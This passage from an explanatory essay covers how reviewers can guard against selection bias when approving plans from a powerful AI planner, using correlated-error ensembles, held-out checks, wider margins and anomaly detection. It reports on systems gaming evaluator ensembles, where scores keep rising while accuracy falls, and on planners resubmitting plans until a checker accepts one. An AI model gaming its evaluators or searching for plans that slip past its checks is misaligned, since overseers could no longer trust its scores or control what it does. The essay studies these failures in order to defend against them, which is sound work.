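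Pairwise correlations between models' errors can understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent, while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3 per cent. The exact gap is uncertain because so few problems defeated every model.

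By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model over 62 tasks, although the other models it tested had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. But versions of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* and 0.60 in Kohli's main test, where they were the most similar pair. Two models' independence on one task is therefore poor evidence of their independence on another. A reviewer would have to measure their independence on forecasts like the ones the decision depends on.

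### Using several coarse models

The reviewer could require a plan to pass several models, which is a simple version of davidad's worst-case check across a set of models. In the example of 1,000 equally harmful plans, one model had a 74 per cent chance of letting at least one through. If a plan must also pass a second model with independent errors of the same size, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.77, the chance is about 28 per cent.

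Taking an average or a majority vote is less strict, and shared errors limit its benefits. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

Researchers have seen the same limit when they train AI systems to score well with a group of judges. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that systems exploited scoring errors less when several models did the scoring, but did not stop, because the models shared some errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding models removes independent errors but leaves shared bias. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a system trained against several evaluators at first became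 more accurate at school mathematics, but with further training its accuracy fell while its scores kept rising.

For the grid, adding a second model would provide little extra protection against a plan that uses up household savings if both models omit those savings. A model built from hospital records and one built from how other countries' grids behaved in cold winters would be more likely to have different errors. Separate teams could also build models without seeing each other's work, but they might still rely on the same data.

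### Checks kept out of the search

A reviewer can remove much of the selection bias by checking the chosen plan with a model that wasn't used to choose it. In the original example, a new estimate with an independent error would average 400 deaths, the true figure, no matter how many plans the planner had considered.

This works only if the planner doesn't keep submitting new plans until the second model accepts one. With the same threshold of 100 deaths, there would be a 49 per cent chance that a plan causing 400 deaths passes within 500 further attempts, even if the planner learns nothing from the rejections. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes a similar point mathematically. It gives a limit on how much a finite search can exploit a panel's errors, but if the search adapts to earlier results, the limit holds only if the errors remain as well behaved as before. The reviewer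 should therefore count rejected plans and apply a stricter standard as the number grows.

### Wider safety margins

Wide margins are effective against lucky errors. Suppose the reviewer approves only plans whose estimates are at least 4.5 standard deviations below the acceptable limit. A planner with 1,000 plans that are actually at the limit then has about a 0.3 per cent chance of getting one approved. With a million such plans, the chance is 97 per cent. A margin of six standard deviations would reduce it to about 0.1 per cent, so widening the margin by a third more than offsets searching a thousand times as many plans.

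This depends on the errors following a bell curve with the same spread for every plan. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies systems that generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. Considering more answers helps if correct answers are more common than incorrect ones among the very highest scores, and harms if they are less common.

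The same can happen with plans. Suppose safe plans have an average safety score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while dangerous plans have an average of 0 but a standard deviation of 2 because the reviewer's model is less accurate for them. If there are equal numbers of each, half of the plans that score above 2 are dangerous. Above 5, dangerous plans outnumber safe ones by nearly 200 to 1. A stricter threshold would make an approved plan more likely to be dangerous, so plans for which the model is less accurate need a wider margin.

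The reviewer could also ask for a less selective choice of plan. Choosing at random from the 100 best-looking of 1,000 equally harmful plans, instead of taking the single best-looking one, would reduce the average overstatement from 3.24 standard deviations to about 1.75. When plans differ in quality, it would also lose nearly half of the real improvement from selection.

### Rejecting unfamiliar plans

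Large errors are most likely where a model has little data, so the reviewer could reject plans that go outside the conditions where the model has worked. In the example from *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, this rule would exclude the extreme treatment. It would also have given a reason to distrust KataGo's confidence in positions with large rings.

The rule depends on how well the reviewer measures familiarity. Every move in the Go games was legal, and most stones were probably in ordinary places, but the overall pattern was unusual. Similarly, a grid plan could keep prices, demand and temperatures within their past ranges but combine them in a way that has never occurred on any grid. If the measure leaves out savings, it won't show that a plan is about to exhaust them.

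The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking inside the AI system instead, to detect when the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond for an unusual reason. This could expose a plan that looks ordinary from outside, but it requires access to the planner's internal calculations and a reliable way to tell a harmless new reason from a dangerous one.

Requiring every part of a plan to be familiar would also rule out many of the plans that make a superhuman planner worth using. The reviewer of the grid plan could approve the new lines and replacement power stations based on past experience, but not the untried software. For the software, they could require a regional trial in which the current operators keep a separate, tested means of control.
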